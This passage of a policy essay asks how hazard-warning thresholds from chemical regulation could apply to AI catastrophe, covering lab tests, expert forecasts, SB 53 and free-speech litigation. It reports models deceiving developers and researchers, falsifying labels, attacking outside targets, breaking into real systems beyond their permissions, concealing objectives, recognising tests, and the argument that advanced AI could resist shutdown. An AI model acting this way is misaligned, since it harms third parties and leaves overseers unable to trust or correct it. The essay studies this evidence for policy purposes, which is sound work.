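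These tests also lack anything like a dose, which toxicologists can raise to see whether tumours increase. The nearest equivalents for an AI model are the number of attempts, the computing power it uses and the access it has, and researchers have no common scale for combining them. The number of attempts alone makes a large difference. If GPT-5.5's real success rate is 20 percent and the attempts are independent, it has an 89 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. But the test had only ten trials, so its result is compatible with a real rate anywhere from about 3 to 56 percent.

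### Experiments in which models deceive or overstep

Laboratory experiments on AI behaviour serve much the same purpose as animal studies of chemicals. Researchers can control the conditions, repeat a trial thousands of times and look for danger signs without hurting anyone. As with animal studies, it is hard to know what the results mean outside the laboratory.

The UK institute gave GPT-6 Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated setting where someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the release, reports that the model took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12 percent). For example, it wrote malicious code for an open-source project and invented identities to deceive the project's developers. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly,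 the number fell to two of 500 (0.4 percent).

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave the model a simulated research task that involved labelling data. The model falsified labels in 0.17 percent of runs, compared with 36 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Across Apollo's tests, however, the model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 41 percent of runs at one setting and 51 percent at the highest setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

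Animal studies don't have this problem, because a rat's tumours do not depend on whether the rat recognises an experiment. An AI model that behaves well only in tests will look safer than it is, while one that attacks outside targets only when it correctly concludes that they are simulated will look more dangerous than it is. The UK institute raised the second possibility about its own results, but noted that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated and then exceeded their limits.

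OpenAI also replayed 54,218 tasks from its own staff's use of its coding tool and counted serious misbehaviour, such as using a secret credential to read messages without permission. An automated monitor flagged 34 responses from the newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and 73 from GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's rate was 0.063 percent, which would still produce about 630 flags a day across a million similar daily tasks. None of the 34 appeared to be part of a wider plan.

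Researchers look for deception partly by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. This is one of their main research methods, and it is becoming less informative. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' did. The model can also do more without writing any reasoning.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more likely to go beyond what a task called for (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar,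 2026) reports that it also tried to deceive OpenAI's own researchers.

OpenAI's decision to cancel the model is unusually credible evidence because the company gave up a product it could have sold. However, cancelling a model may also make a company look responsible and its technology look powerful. An IARC working group could not rely on the company's account, because IARC's rules call for studies that outsiders can examine.

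Together, the experiments are sufficient evidence that current models sometimes deceive people and exceed their instructions, since several teams have found this in more than one model. The evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe seems "limited", because these behaviours are more like benign tumours in a cancer study than malignant ones. Falsifying a label is much less serious than escaping human control, although the same tendency in a far more capable system might lead to that.

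### The argument for loss of control, and the case against it

One kind of evidence is a theoretical argument for how AI could cause a catastrophe. Developers train AI systems to get results, but they cannot check exactly which goals training produces. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more money, computing power and access, and harder to achieve if someone switches the system off. A system much more capable than people might therefore try to acquire resources and resist correction, and it might succeed.

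Competition makes it hard for any AI developer to stop. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls this a collective action problem and gives the example of Elon Musk, who joined the race believing it would go ahead without him.

Some people who make this argument work in the industry. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has described AI agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the researcher Paul Christiano now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

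In the Hugging Face breach, models with a narrow goal acquired access that nobody had given them, which supports one step of the argument. There is no comparable evidence for the last step, in which a system successfully resists everyone who tries to stop it. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, but they relied on evidence published before December 2025, which predates both the breach and GPT-6 Astra.

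The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case against alarm in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change the world about as much, and as gradually, as electricity did. They argue that inventing a method is quick, but organisations take decades to rebuild their work around it and move most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. That leaves time to notice and correct problems.

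Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish between capability and power. A capable system can do little damage if people limit its access, monitor it and keep the ability to shut it down, as they already do with other hazardous technology. They regard catastrophic misalignment, in which a system pursues harmful goals of its own, as speculative, and would rather make society resilient to many kinds of shock than build policy around that risk. Both contributed to the international review, Kapoor in its writing group and Narayanan as a senior adviser.

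The breach provides some evidence for each side. Slow adoption gave no protection, because the models did their damage inside the developer's own laboratory before any customer had used the most capable of them. But ordinary security eventually worked, since staff at both companies noticed the activity and Hugging Face shut it out. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether such defences will keep pace as the models improve. Nobody can settle that by studying current models, but their written reasoning reveals less than it used to, which counts somewhat against Narayanan and Kapoor.

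Experiments support the early steps of the argument for loss of control but not the last one, so the evidence for the mechanism is "limited". A panel that gave more weight to the early steps could defend a rating of "strong", just as toxicologists sometimes accept a mechanism before they have seen every stage of it in people.

### What experts estimate

In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, 1,321 answered a question about the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent, which indicates that a minority gave very high figures. Between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was worded. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the framing of the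 questions.

Survey answers also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey that put nearly the same question to people attending an event on the subject at Harvard University. Their median answer was about 50 percent, ten times that of the researchers. People who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried than most.

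Newer panels specify the outcome and the date. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a group of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who make monthly forecasts. In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the chance that, within five years, AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 percent of the world's people.

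*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2025 survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of risk. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's reasoning in between. Assuming that nobody took extra precautions, the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 at 10 percent or more for 18 of the 24 risks. With practical precautions, that number fell to five.

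| Who estimated | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | Median 5 percent, mean 16.2 percent |
| LEAP experts, mid-2026 | AI kills over 10 percent of humanity | Median 0.3 percent by 2030, 2 percent by 2050, 5 percent by 2100 |
| Four AI models, September 2026 | Much the same | Median 0.47 percent by 2030, 6 percent by 2050, 12.3 percent by 2100 |
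| Delphi experts, late 2025 | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable social harm, from dangerous AI capabilities | Mean 21.5 percent by 2030 (16.9–26.4) |
| LEAP experts, mid-2026 | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage from one AI-driven event | Median 62 percent by 2050 |

The Delphi figure for 2030 is about 70 times LEAP's, probably mostly because the two studies define catastrophe differently. A financial crash that killed nobody could count as catastrophic in the Delphi study, while LEAP requires more than 800 million deaths. The Delphi experts also rated only the risks in their own field, and people may choose a field because its risks worry them. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of belief, not as calibrated frequencies.

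LEAP's forecasts depend heavily on how fast AI improves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 at 1 percent if progress is slow and 5 percent if it is rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. For 2030, the figures were 0.08 percent for slow progress and 1 percent for rapid progress. Some forecasters thought smaller disasters would lead governments to act before one could reach the scale of a catastrophe.

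The forecasts by AI models come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), which introduces a dashboard that combines forecasts from four leading systems. Their forecasts for 2050 range from 1.5 percent (Anthropic's Opus 5) to 7.5 percent (GPT-6 Astra). One model matched the best human forecasters on the institute's benchmark in July 2026. But the models were trained on what people have written about AI risk, so their agreement with people adds little evidence.

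Medians also don't show how widely individual estimates vary. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects estimates of the probability of "doom" from AI, ranging from below 0.01 percent, from the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99.9 percent, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Several other prominent figures give estimates between 10 and 50 percent. The list exaggerates their disagreement because they do not all mean the same thing by "doom" or have the same dates in mind, but no shared definition would reconcile the lowest and highest estimates.

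Researchers' concerns do not simply follow these probabilities. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers. The team's account for Responsible AI UK, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, concludes that existential threats are not the researchers' main worry. Yet in another survey, more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). These results are compatible, because someone can give extinction a 5 percent chance, worry more about misinformation, and want a slowdown for both reasons.

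Sceptics reject numerical estimates of this risk. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, responds to the head of alignment science at Anthropic, another leading developer, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. She objects that such figures sound scientific but have no data behind them. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argued more fully that a probability can come from the frequency of similar past events or from a well-tested theory, as with the chance of an asteroid impact, and that neither exists for AI catastrophe. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, and forecasters who are good at predicting elections have not shown that they can predict unprecedented disasters.

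Nobody can check forecasts of AI catastrophe in time to decide whether to require warnings. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3 percent and another puts it at 10 percent. If no catastrophe occurs, the first will have considered that outcome 99.7 percent likely and the second 90 percent, so the result will only slightly favour the first. This does not by itself justify ignoring the estimates, because policymakers who decide not to warn are also assuming a probability, usually without stating it.

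A panel using IARC's rules would not grade expert estimates. IARC brings experts together to interpret evidence and does not count their opinions as evidence. Forecasters base their estimates on the same incidents, tests and arguments that the panel would already have considered, so treating a survey of them as separate evidence would count that material twice.

### Where the comparison with chemicals breaks down

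| Kind of evidence | Counterpart for chemicals | Grade for catastrophe | What would raise the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm already observed | Studies of people | Inadequate | A near miss, or a smaller disaster with the same cause |
| Capability tests | Research on mechanisms | Limited | Controlled trials in which models help novices past the practical barriers |
| Deception and overstepping | Animal studies | Limited | Severe cases in several developers' models, in settings that the models do not take for tests |
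| Theoretical arguments | Research on mechanisms | Limited | Experiments that support the last step |
| Expert estimates | None | Not graded | Nothing, since they interpret the other evidence |

On these grades, AI would fall into Group 3 of IARC's scheme, "not classifiable", which also includes coffee. If the panel considered the evidence on mechanisms strong, AI would move up to Group 2B, "possibly". The EU's criteria are easier to meet, because limited evidence from animals can be enough for the label "suspected". The result depends heavily on one debatable grade and on which scheme the panel uses. Putting AI in Group 3 would also be misleading, because many people would take it to mean that scientists had looked and found little to worry about.

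The speed at which AI models change is a worse problem. IARC took almost 14 months from announcing its evaluation of cannabis smoking to publishing the result, during which cannabis smoke stayed the same. In September 2026 alone, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and two related models and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6 Astra behaved better than its predecessor on most of OpenAI's tests, while GPT-6.1 Astra, its planned successor, behaved worse, so a grade for one model may be too high or too low for the next.

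A panel could instead grade a class of systems defined by a capability, such as hacking well-protected networks without human guidance. The grade would still apply when a developer replaced one model with another. IARC has a similar rule for chemicals, but it applies to an agent only if other members of the agent's class are already in Group 1 or 2A. No AI system is in either group under the grades above.

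## Which threshold could govern warnings about AI catastrophe

California and the European Union already require AI developers to assess catastrophic risks, and New York will do so from January 2027. Legislators adopted these rules without waiting for a panel to grade the evidence on AI catastrophe. US securities law also requires companies that sell shares to describe their main risks to investors. None of these rules requires a warning to the people who use AI. A law that did would need its own threshold, and the existing rules are a guide to what legislators and companies will accept.

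### Triggers already in use

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to frontier AI developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models. The text archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on such a model will "materially contribute to" a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

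California's law does not specify how probable a risk must be to count as "foreseeable" or how much evidence makes it material. But the law counts fairly small harms as catastrophes. Forecasters on the LEAP panel gave a median 62 percent chance that by 2050 a single AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. They put the chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by then at 2 percent. A risk can therefore be foreseeable under the law even if most experts think the end of civilisation is unlikely.

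The duty to publish depends on size, not on evidence of danger. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the fuller duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. When these companies release a new model, they must publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A company that finds its model harmless still has to publish. This avoids a problem with Proposition 65, which gives manufacturers a reason to leave chemicals untested.

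Evidence matters more once something has gone wrong. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Most of the definition requires a death, an injury or a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially greater catastrophic risk.

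The break-in at Hugging Face would probably not count as a reportable incident. It injured nobody, and OpenAI described models exploiting software flaws during a test, not deceiving their developer. This is a serious gap in the law, because a hazard panel would learn more from near misses than from almost anything else. Even if the break-in were reported, the public would learn little, because the reports are exempt from the state's public records law and the annual summary that starts in 2027 will be anonymized.

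New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that amendments adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk and its thresholds for computing power and revenue. The earlier bill was narrower because it required harm to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. If "probable" means more likely than not, a danger that experts gave a 2 percent chance of occurring would not have qualified, however many people it might kill.

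Developers can use a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety commitments, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories specify what level of systemic risk they will accept, then use that level to decide whether to go ahead with a model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies choose the level themselves but must do so in advance and in measurable terms, so they cannot relax it just before a launch.

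The EU code sets an evidentiary threshold for reporting incidents. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives the example of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, which a signatory must report if its model caused the disruption or is "reasonably suspected" of causing it. This threshold is close to the "reasonable evidence" that triggers a required warning on American drug labels, and it is much better suited to early notice than California's list of deaths and injuries. But the reports go to regulators, so they do not warn the public.

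### Safeguards for dangers that nobody could rule out

Developers have sometimes acted on weaker evidence than a warning law would need. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with what it calls AI Safety Level 3 protections, which include filters against questions about making weapons and stronger security against theft of the model. The company had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but said it could no longer rule this out as it had for every earlier model. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on the web, as highly capable in biology and added the matching safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

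Both companies place the burden of proof on showing that their own product is safe, as EU food law does with additives. The cost formula supports this approach because a filter does little harm beyond refusing some questions from honest biologists, and it works even on users who don't read warnings. A printed warning based on the same evidence would prevent far less harm, so it would be worthwhile only at a higher probability of danger.

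Anthropic's later statements suggest that its precaution was not a false alarm. In October 2026 it told investors that its most capable models "have demonstrated" capabilities that could meaningfully help people trying to develop chemical, biological or other dangerous weapons, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). In 17 months the company went from being unable to rule out a danger to affirming part of it, though its statement does not establish that a novice could finish a weapon.

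The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards before release when a model reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability. At the "Critical" level, which GPT-6 Astra has since reached for hacking, it also calls for safeguards during development. Anthropic has kept its protection levels and has assessed how much catastrophic risk its systems pose, in a report of more than 100 pages with one appendix redacted.

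Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. The organisers of a Center for AI Safety statement against the company cited that decision in November. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's share prospectus that the company will accept outside evaluators on its premises but will slow down only if the whole industry does (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). Voluntary thresholds have led to real precautions, but a company can lower one when it becomes expensive, which is the main reason to put a threshold in law.

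### What developers tell investors

Anthropic published that prospectus, known as an S-1, on 26 October 2026, before its first sale of shares to the public. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that risk factors take up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX, the rocket company that owns xAI. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the length of the risk factors at about 69,800 words, more than four times as many as Meta used when it went public.

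In the key sentence, Anthropic reports that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI, without appropriate safeguards, could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz objects that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and thinks it plays the danger down. The grammar matters because a statement that people have raised concerns can be true whether or not the danger is real or the company believes in it.

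Anthropic makes stronger claims in other passages. It warns that highly autonomous systems could take harmful actions "independently and at scale", because of misalignment, mistakes in specifying their goals or self-preserving behaviour. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company's models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure their alignment may decline. The company also warns that the insurance industry as a whole may be unable to cover a catastrophic incident.

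The prospectus also reports that four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during hacking tests. One of them found a password, used it to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and read somebody's personal information. Mills reports that Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their tasks or tried to evade oversight. With the Hugging Face breach, models from two developers have now broken into real systems during tests, which is better evidence than either case alone.

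Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) discusses how lawyers would handle the risk of an AI catastrophe in a share offering. Shareholders can lose no more than the price of their shares. At the LEAP panel's median estimate of a 0.3 percent chance of catastrophe by 2030, their expected loss would be 0.3 percent of their investment, which many would ignore. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent, and an expected loss of that size would plainly be material.

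Securities law measures a catastrophe by its effect on the company, which leaves out nearly all of the harm. An incident that killed 50 people and led to a ban could matter as much to a shareholder as one that killed everybody. This explains why Anthropic repeatedly warns about risks to its reputation and finances, including the risk that an accident with a competitor's model could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation.

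Companies also differ widely in what they disclose. The summary of main risks in SpaceX's *S-1/A* lists AI regulation, chip and power supplies, and the newness of its AI business, but not catastrophe. A fuller passage covers deepfakes, bias, "AI deception" and the company's "Unhinged" voice mode, largely as sources of lawsuits and bad publicity. According to WIRED, safety groups wrote a letter urging SpaceX to tell investors whether xAI would keep developing frontier models and, if so, to publish a safety plan.

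The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI ruled out a public share sale in 2026, so there is no equivalent OpenAI prospectus to compare. The contrast between Anthropic and SpaceX is hard to explain by the evidence, since both train large general-purpose models. The contrast depends more on how each company sees itself, which makes materiality a poor threshold for a warning that should be the same for everyone.

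### Facts and judgements in xAI v. Bonta

Any American warning law would also have to survive free speech review, and the first major test for AI is under way. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish high-level summaries of their training data, including its sources, its approximate size and whether it contains copyrighted material. xAI sued to block the law. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) explains xAI's argument that the law takes trade secrets without compensation and compels speech. OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted summaries without suing.

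On 4 March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013 while the case continued. He held that the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people compare the AI models on the market, and suggested that they might well be purely factual and uncontroversial. He still applied intermediate scrutiny instead of the more lenient Zauderer test, because the Supreme Court has hardly used Zauderer outside misleading advertising. He warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" later. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation, supported the law in July (*xAI v. Bonta*, 2026), and both sides were still filing briefs after that.

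In *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) conclude from the case that legislators should ask companies for facts rather than judgements, connect the disclosure to a product and how people use it, and avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a contested issue.

Two earlier Ninth Circuit decisions show why. The court blocked a law that made social media companies report on how they moderate hate speech and misinformation, and another that made online services report on the risks their products pose to children. It held that neither kind of report was commercial speech, so it applied strict scrutiny, the hardest test, which requires the government to have a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn law.

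On this reasoning, the most important part of SB 53, the assessment of catastrophic risk, is also the easiest to challenge. It requires a judgement rather than a fact such as a release date, much like the reports on children's safety and climate risk that the Ninth Circuit has blocked. California can answer that SB 53 dictates little of the content, since each developer chooses its own methods and capability levels, and that developers can redact trade secrets. But the state does define the catastrophe that they must write about.

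### Six candidate thresholds

The table applies six possible thresholds to a law that would require developers to warn about catastrophe. The predictions in the column on the courts are based on the chemical cases and *xAI v. Bonta*.

| Threshold | Who decides | Does today's evidence meet it? | US free speech review | What the reader could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard finding by an independent panel | Scientists | No for catastrophe, yes for break-ins | Likely to fail if the panel stands alone | Very little |
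| Wording graded by evidence | Legislators set the grades, and a panel or the developer assigns them | Yes, for the weakest grade | Likely to fail | Very little, and many would misread it |
| Reasonable evidence of a causal link | The developer, then a regulator | Yes for break-ins, arguably for catastrophe | Could survive for harm already seen | Limit what the model can reach |
| Probability times magnitude | Government analysts | Yes, on almost any estimate | Likely to fail | Support or oppose regulation |
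| Statement of how far experts disagree | Whoever runs the survey | Yes | Doubtful | Form a rough idea of the danger |
| The company's test results and stated beliefs | Legislators choose the tests, and the developer reports | It needs no evidence of danger | Best chance of the six | Compare models and limit access |

An independent panel would be the closest equivalent of IARC. It would struggle to find members, because many of the people who know frontier models best work for the developers or own shares in them, and IARC's rules would keep them from voting. The panel would also need access to evidence that companies hold. If it used only public studies, as IARC does, it could not have relied on OpenAI's account of why the company cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra.

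The panel's finding would carry little legal weight on its own. The courts rejected the glyphosate warning because IARC was almost alone in its conclusion, and a new AI panel would start out alone too. Its finding would still be worth having, because a consensus can't form until one body publishes a conclusion and others review the same evidence and agree or disagree.

Graded wording, as on European chemical labels, would let a law describe limited evidence honestly. "Suspected of being able to cause a catastrophe" is about as strong a claim as the present evidence supports. But people might overestimate the danger. The students in Spedden and Ryan's experiment took "possible" to mean 43 percent on average. A reader who took a graded AI warning that way would estimate the danger at more than 20 times the LEAP panel's median for 2050. A court blocked San Francisco's factsheet on cell phones,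 which used the words "possible carcinogen", even though the factsheet was mostly true.

The standard for medicines would suit AI warnings fairly well. American drug labels can warn of a reaction based on animal studies alone, and experiments in which models deceive people or attack outside systems are reasonably comparable evidence. The standard also puts the duty to warn on the company that sees the evidence first. But AI has no equivalent of the FDA, which can reject a warning that the evidence does not support. Without such a regulator, cautious lawyers would list every danger they could think of, as they already do in share prospectuses.

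Multiplying probability by magnitude gives the clearest answer but the least useful one. LEAP's 0.3 percent chance that AI will kill at least 800 million people by 2030 implies 2.4 million expected deaths, or a loss of $24 trillion at $10 million per death. A $50 million label would break even if it prevented 1/480,000 of that expected loss. At a 0.01 percent chance, the upper end of Yann LeCun's estimate, it would have to prevent 1/16,000 of a smaller expected loss.

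People whose probability estimates differ by a factor of thirty should therefore reach the same conclusion, provided that a label prevents any harm. The formula shifts the argument from how likely the catastrophe is to whether a warning would make any difference, which hardly anybody has studied. The formula would not help a state in court, because judges have asked whether experts agree that a risk exists, not how large it would be.

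A legislature could require a statement of disagreement whenever, say, a quarter of qualified researchers put the chance of a catastrophe at 10 percent or more, even if experts did not agree on a number. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, which met that condition. But somebody must decide who is qualified and how to phrase the question, and both choices can change the answer a great deal, as the survey at the Harvard event showed.

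The Ninth Circuit would be hard to persuade to accept such a statement, because it rejected an accurate account of the dispute over glyphosate. California might argue that the two cases differ because most pesticide regulators had rejected IARC's conclusion, while no comparable group has examined AI catastrophe and dismissed it. That argument helps, but the majority objected mainly to the deep scientific debate over glyphosate, and there is clearly a deep debate about AI too.

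Disclosure of test results avoids most of these problems because it requires the developer to report what happened and leaves the conclusion to others. It follows Sokhansanj and Arnold's advice closely. A rate of misbehaviour is a fact about a product, and it helps customers compare models, which was Judge Bernal's reason for treating the training-data summaries as commercial speech. The law would have to specify the tests, because if developers could choose their own, the company that tested most carefully would have the worst results to report.

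Test results have a weakness that chemical measurements lack, because a model may recognise that it is being tested. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes a draft prospectus that gave models' awareness of monitoring as one reason why safety is hard to assess. A low score on a test for dangerous behaviour may mean that the model generally behaves well, or that it behaved well because it guessed it was being tested. Developers should therefore have to publish, beside the score, how often the model made that guess.

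A company's stated beliefs differ from its test results because they are opinions. Still, it is a fact that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of AI catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent, and a law could require Anthropic to repeat that figure to customers. Requiring a chief executive who has never given a figure to produce one would compel an opinion, and courts give opinions especially strong protection.

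### Three draft warnings

Writing the text of a warning exposes problems that a general threshold can hide. The simplest version would resemble the labels on cigarettes:

> WARNING: Advanced AI may cause human extinction.

A label stating that AI "may" cause a catastrophe would be short, and everybody would understand it. But "may" doesn't indicate whether the chance is one in three or one in ten thousand, and the same words would have to appear on the most dangerous model and the safest. The label would also make the risk sound more settled than the evidence is. A court might not treat the label as commercial speech, since it has so little to do with choosing a product. The court would then apply strict scrutiny, which the label would almost certainly fail.

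A second version reports what experts think:

Experts disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5 percent for the chance of human extinction or similar permanent disempowerment.

This account is fairer, and it lets readers see that the danger is neither certain nor absurd. Its weakness is that it depends on which survey is chosen. Researchers answered this one before the Hugging Face breach and before any model had reached OpenAI's "Critical" level for hacking, and the question had no end date. LEAP's median of 2 percent by 2050, for a differently defined disaster, would sound less alarming and be just as accurate. A state that picked either figure would be accused of taking a side.

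The last version uses results from the tests of GPT-6 Astra:

> In a 2026 safety test, this model took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. That fell to 2 of 500 runs when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. Limiting what the model can access is recommended.

Every number in this text is a measurement, and an office manager can follow the advice. Like Berkeley's cell phone notice, the text describes a product and how to use it, so it has a reasonable chance of surviving a legal challenge. The instruction at the end is the part most open to challenge, because a developer could call it a judgement. The text also needs the UK institute's caveat that the model may have attacked the targets only because it took them for simulations.

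The larger drawback of a warning limited to facts is that it omits the possibility of catastrophe. A customer would learn that the model sometimes attacks computers, but not why some people think this could lead to catastrophe. A law that requires only facts can inform people who already follow the debate, but others would have to work out the connection themselves.

### A danger that buyers cannot avoid

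People can avoid whatever danger saccharin poses by no longer using it, but cancelling a subscription to an AI model does not reduce their exposure to an AI catastrophe. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers, and they could have done so whether or not Hugging Face's staff had bought anything from OpenAI.

Customers could still protect everyone if enough of them left, but a small loss would have little effect. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's three-month revenue growth at 45 percent and calls that a slow quarter. At that rate, a warning that drove away customers who account for 5 percent of its revenue would set the company back by less than two weeks. Most of them would probably switch to a competitor, so the effect on the industry would be even smaller.

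A label for ordinary users would have an *e*, the share of harm it prevents, close to zero, so the formula would not justify it however likely the catastrophe was. The readers who matter are those who can change how developers build these systems or what the systems can access. They are more like the engineers in the dam example, who can choose another sealant, than the residents downstream.

Business customers are one such group, since they decide which passwords and networks an AI agent gets. Insurers are another. Anthropic has warned that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe, which gives insurers good reason to want comparable test results, and they can refuse cover to a developer that will not provide them. Officials can do more than either group because they can impose the safeguards on everyone.

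Comparable figures could also change what developers do, as the trans fat label led manufacturers to change their margarine. In one of Apollo's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified labels about 200 times as often as GPT-6 Astra. If every developer had to publish that rate for every model, those with the highest rates would lose careful customers. They would also have a reason to train their models to pass that specific test, so an outside body would need to keep changing it.

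The general public needs to know about the danger mainly as voters. They do not need a warning when they open a chatbot, because they can do nothing differently at that moment to avoid a catastrophe. The argument that a state can spread its message itself is weak for weedkiller, since a gardener about to spray can act on a label, but it is stronger here. A government can publish its own assessment without giving developers grounds to complain of compelled speech.

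### Developers who agree with the warning

Monsanto always denied that glyphosate causes cancer, whereas several AI leaders say openly that their technology might kill everyone. In 2026, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported slowing the development of more powerful models, according to The National. A label warning Anthropic's customers of catastrophe would state something that the company's chief executive believes.

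The glyphosate warning failed because the businesses rejected its message and scientists disagreed about the hazard. Anthropic would have trouble raising the first objection against a sentence from its own prospectus. The second still applies, because scientists are also divided over AI catastrophe. A warning law would also have to cover developers whose leaders think the danger is fanciful, and those developers could raise the first objection in court.

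An admission is stronger evidence when it hurts whoever makes it. A cigarette company that concedes smoking kills loses customers, so people have good reason to believe it. But Ortutay suggests that AI's enormous risk, combined with its enormous potential, is in some ways Anthropic's main selling point. A thorough list of risks also protects a company when shareholders sue. Mowshowitz, however, thinks the company understated the danger to look normal to investors. Since Anthropic may have had motives both to exaggerate and to understate the danger, its warning deserves some weight, but much less than the four break-ins it disclosed at the same time.

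A legislature could still use such admissions by requiring developers to tell customers whatever they tell investors about catastrophic risk. It would not have to decide who is right, and each company would supply its own text. But the rule would favor companies that disclose less. Anthropic would have pages to reproduce, while SpaceX, judging by its summary of main risks, might have almost nothing. At the next share offering, every company's lawyers would therefore advise it to write less.

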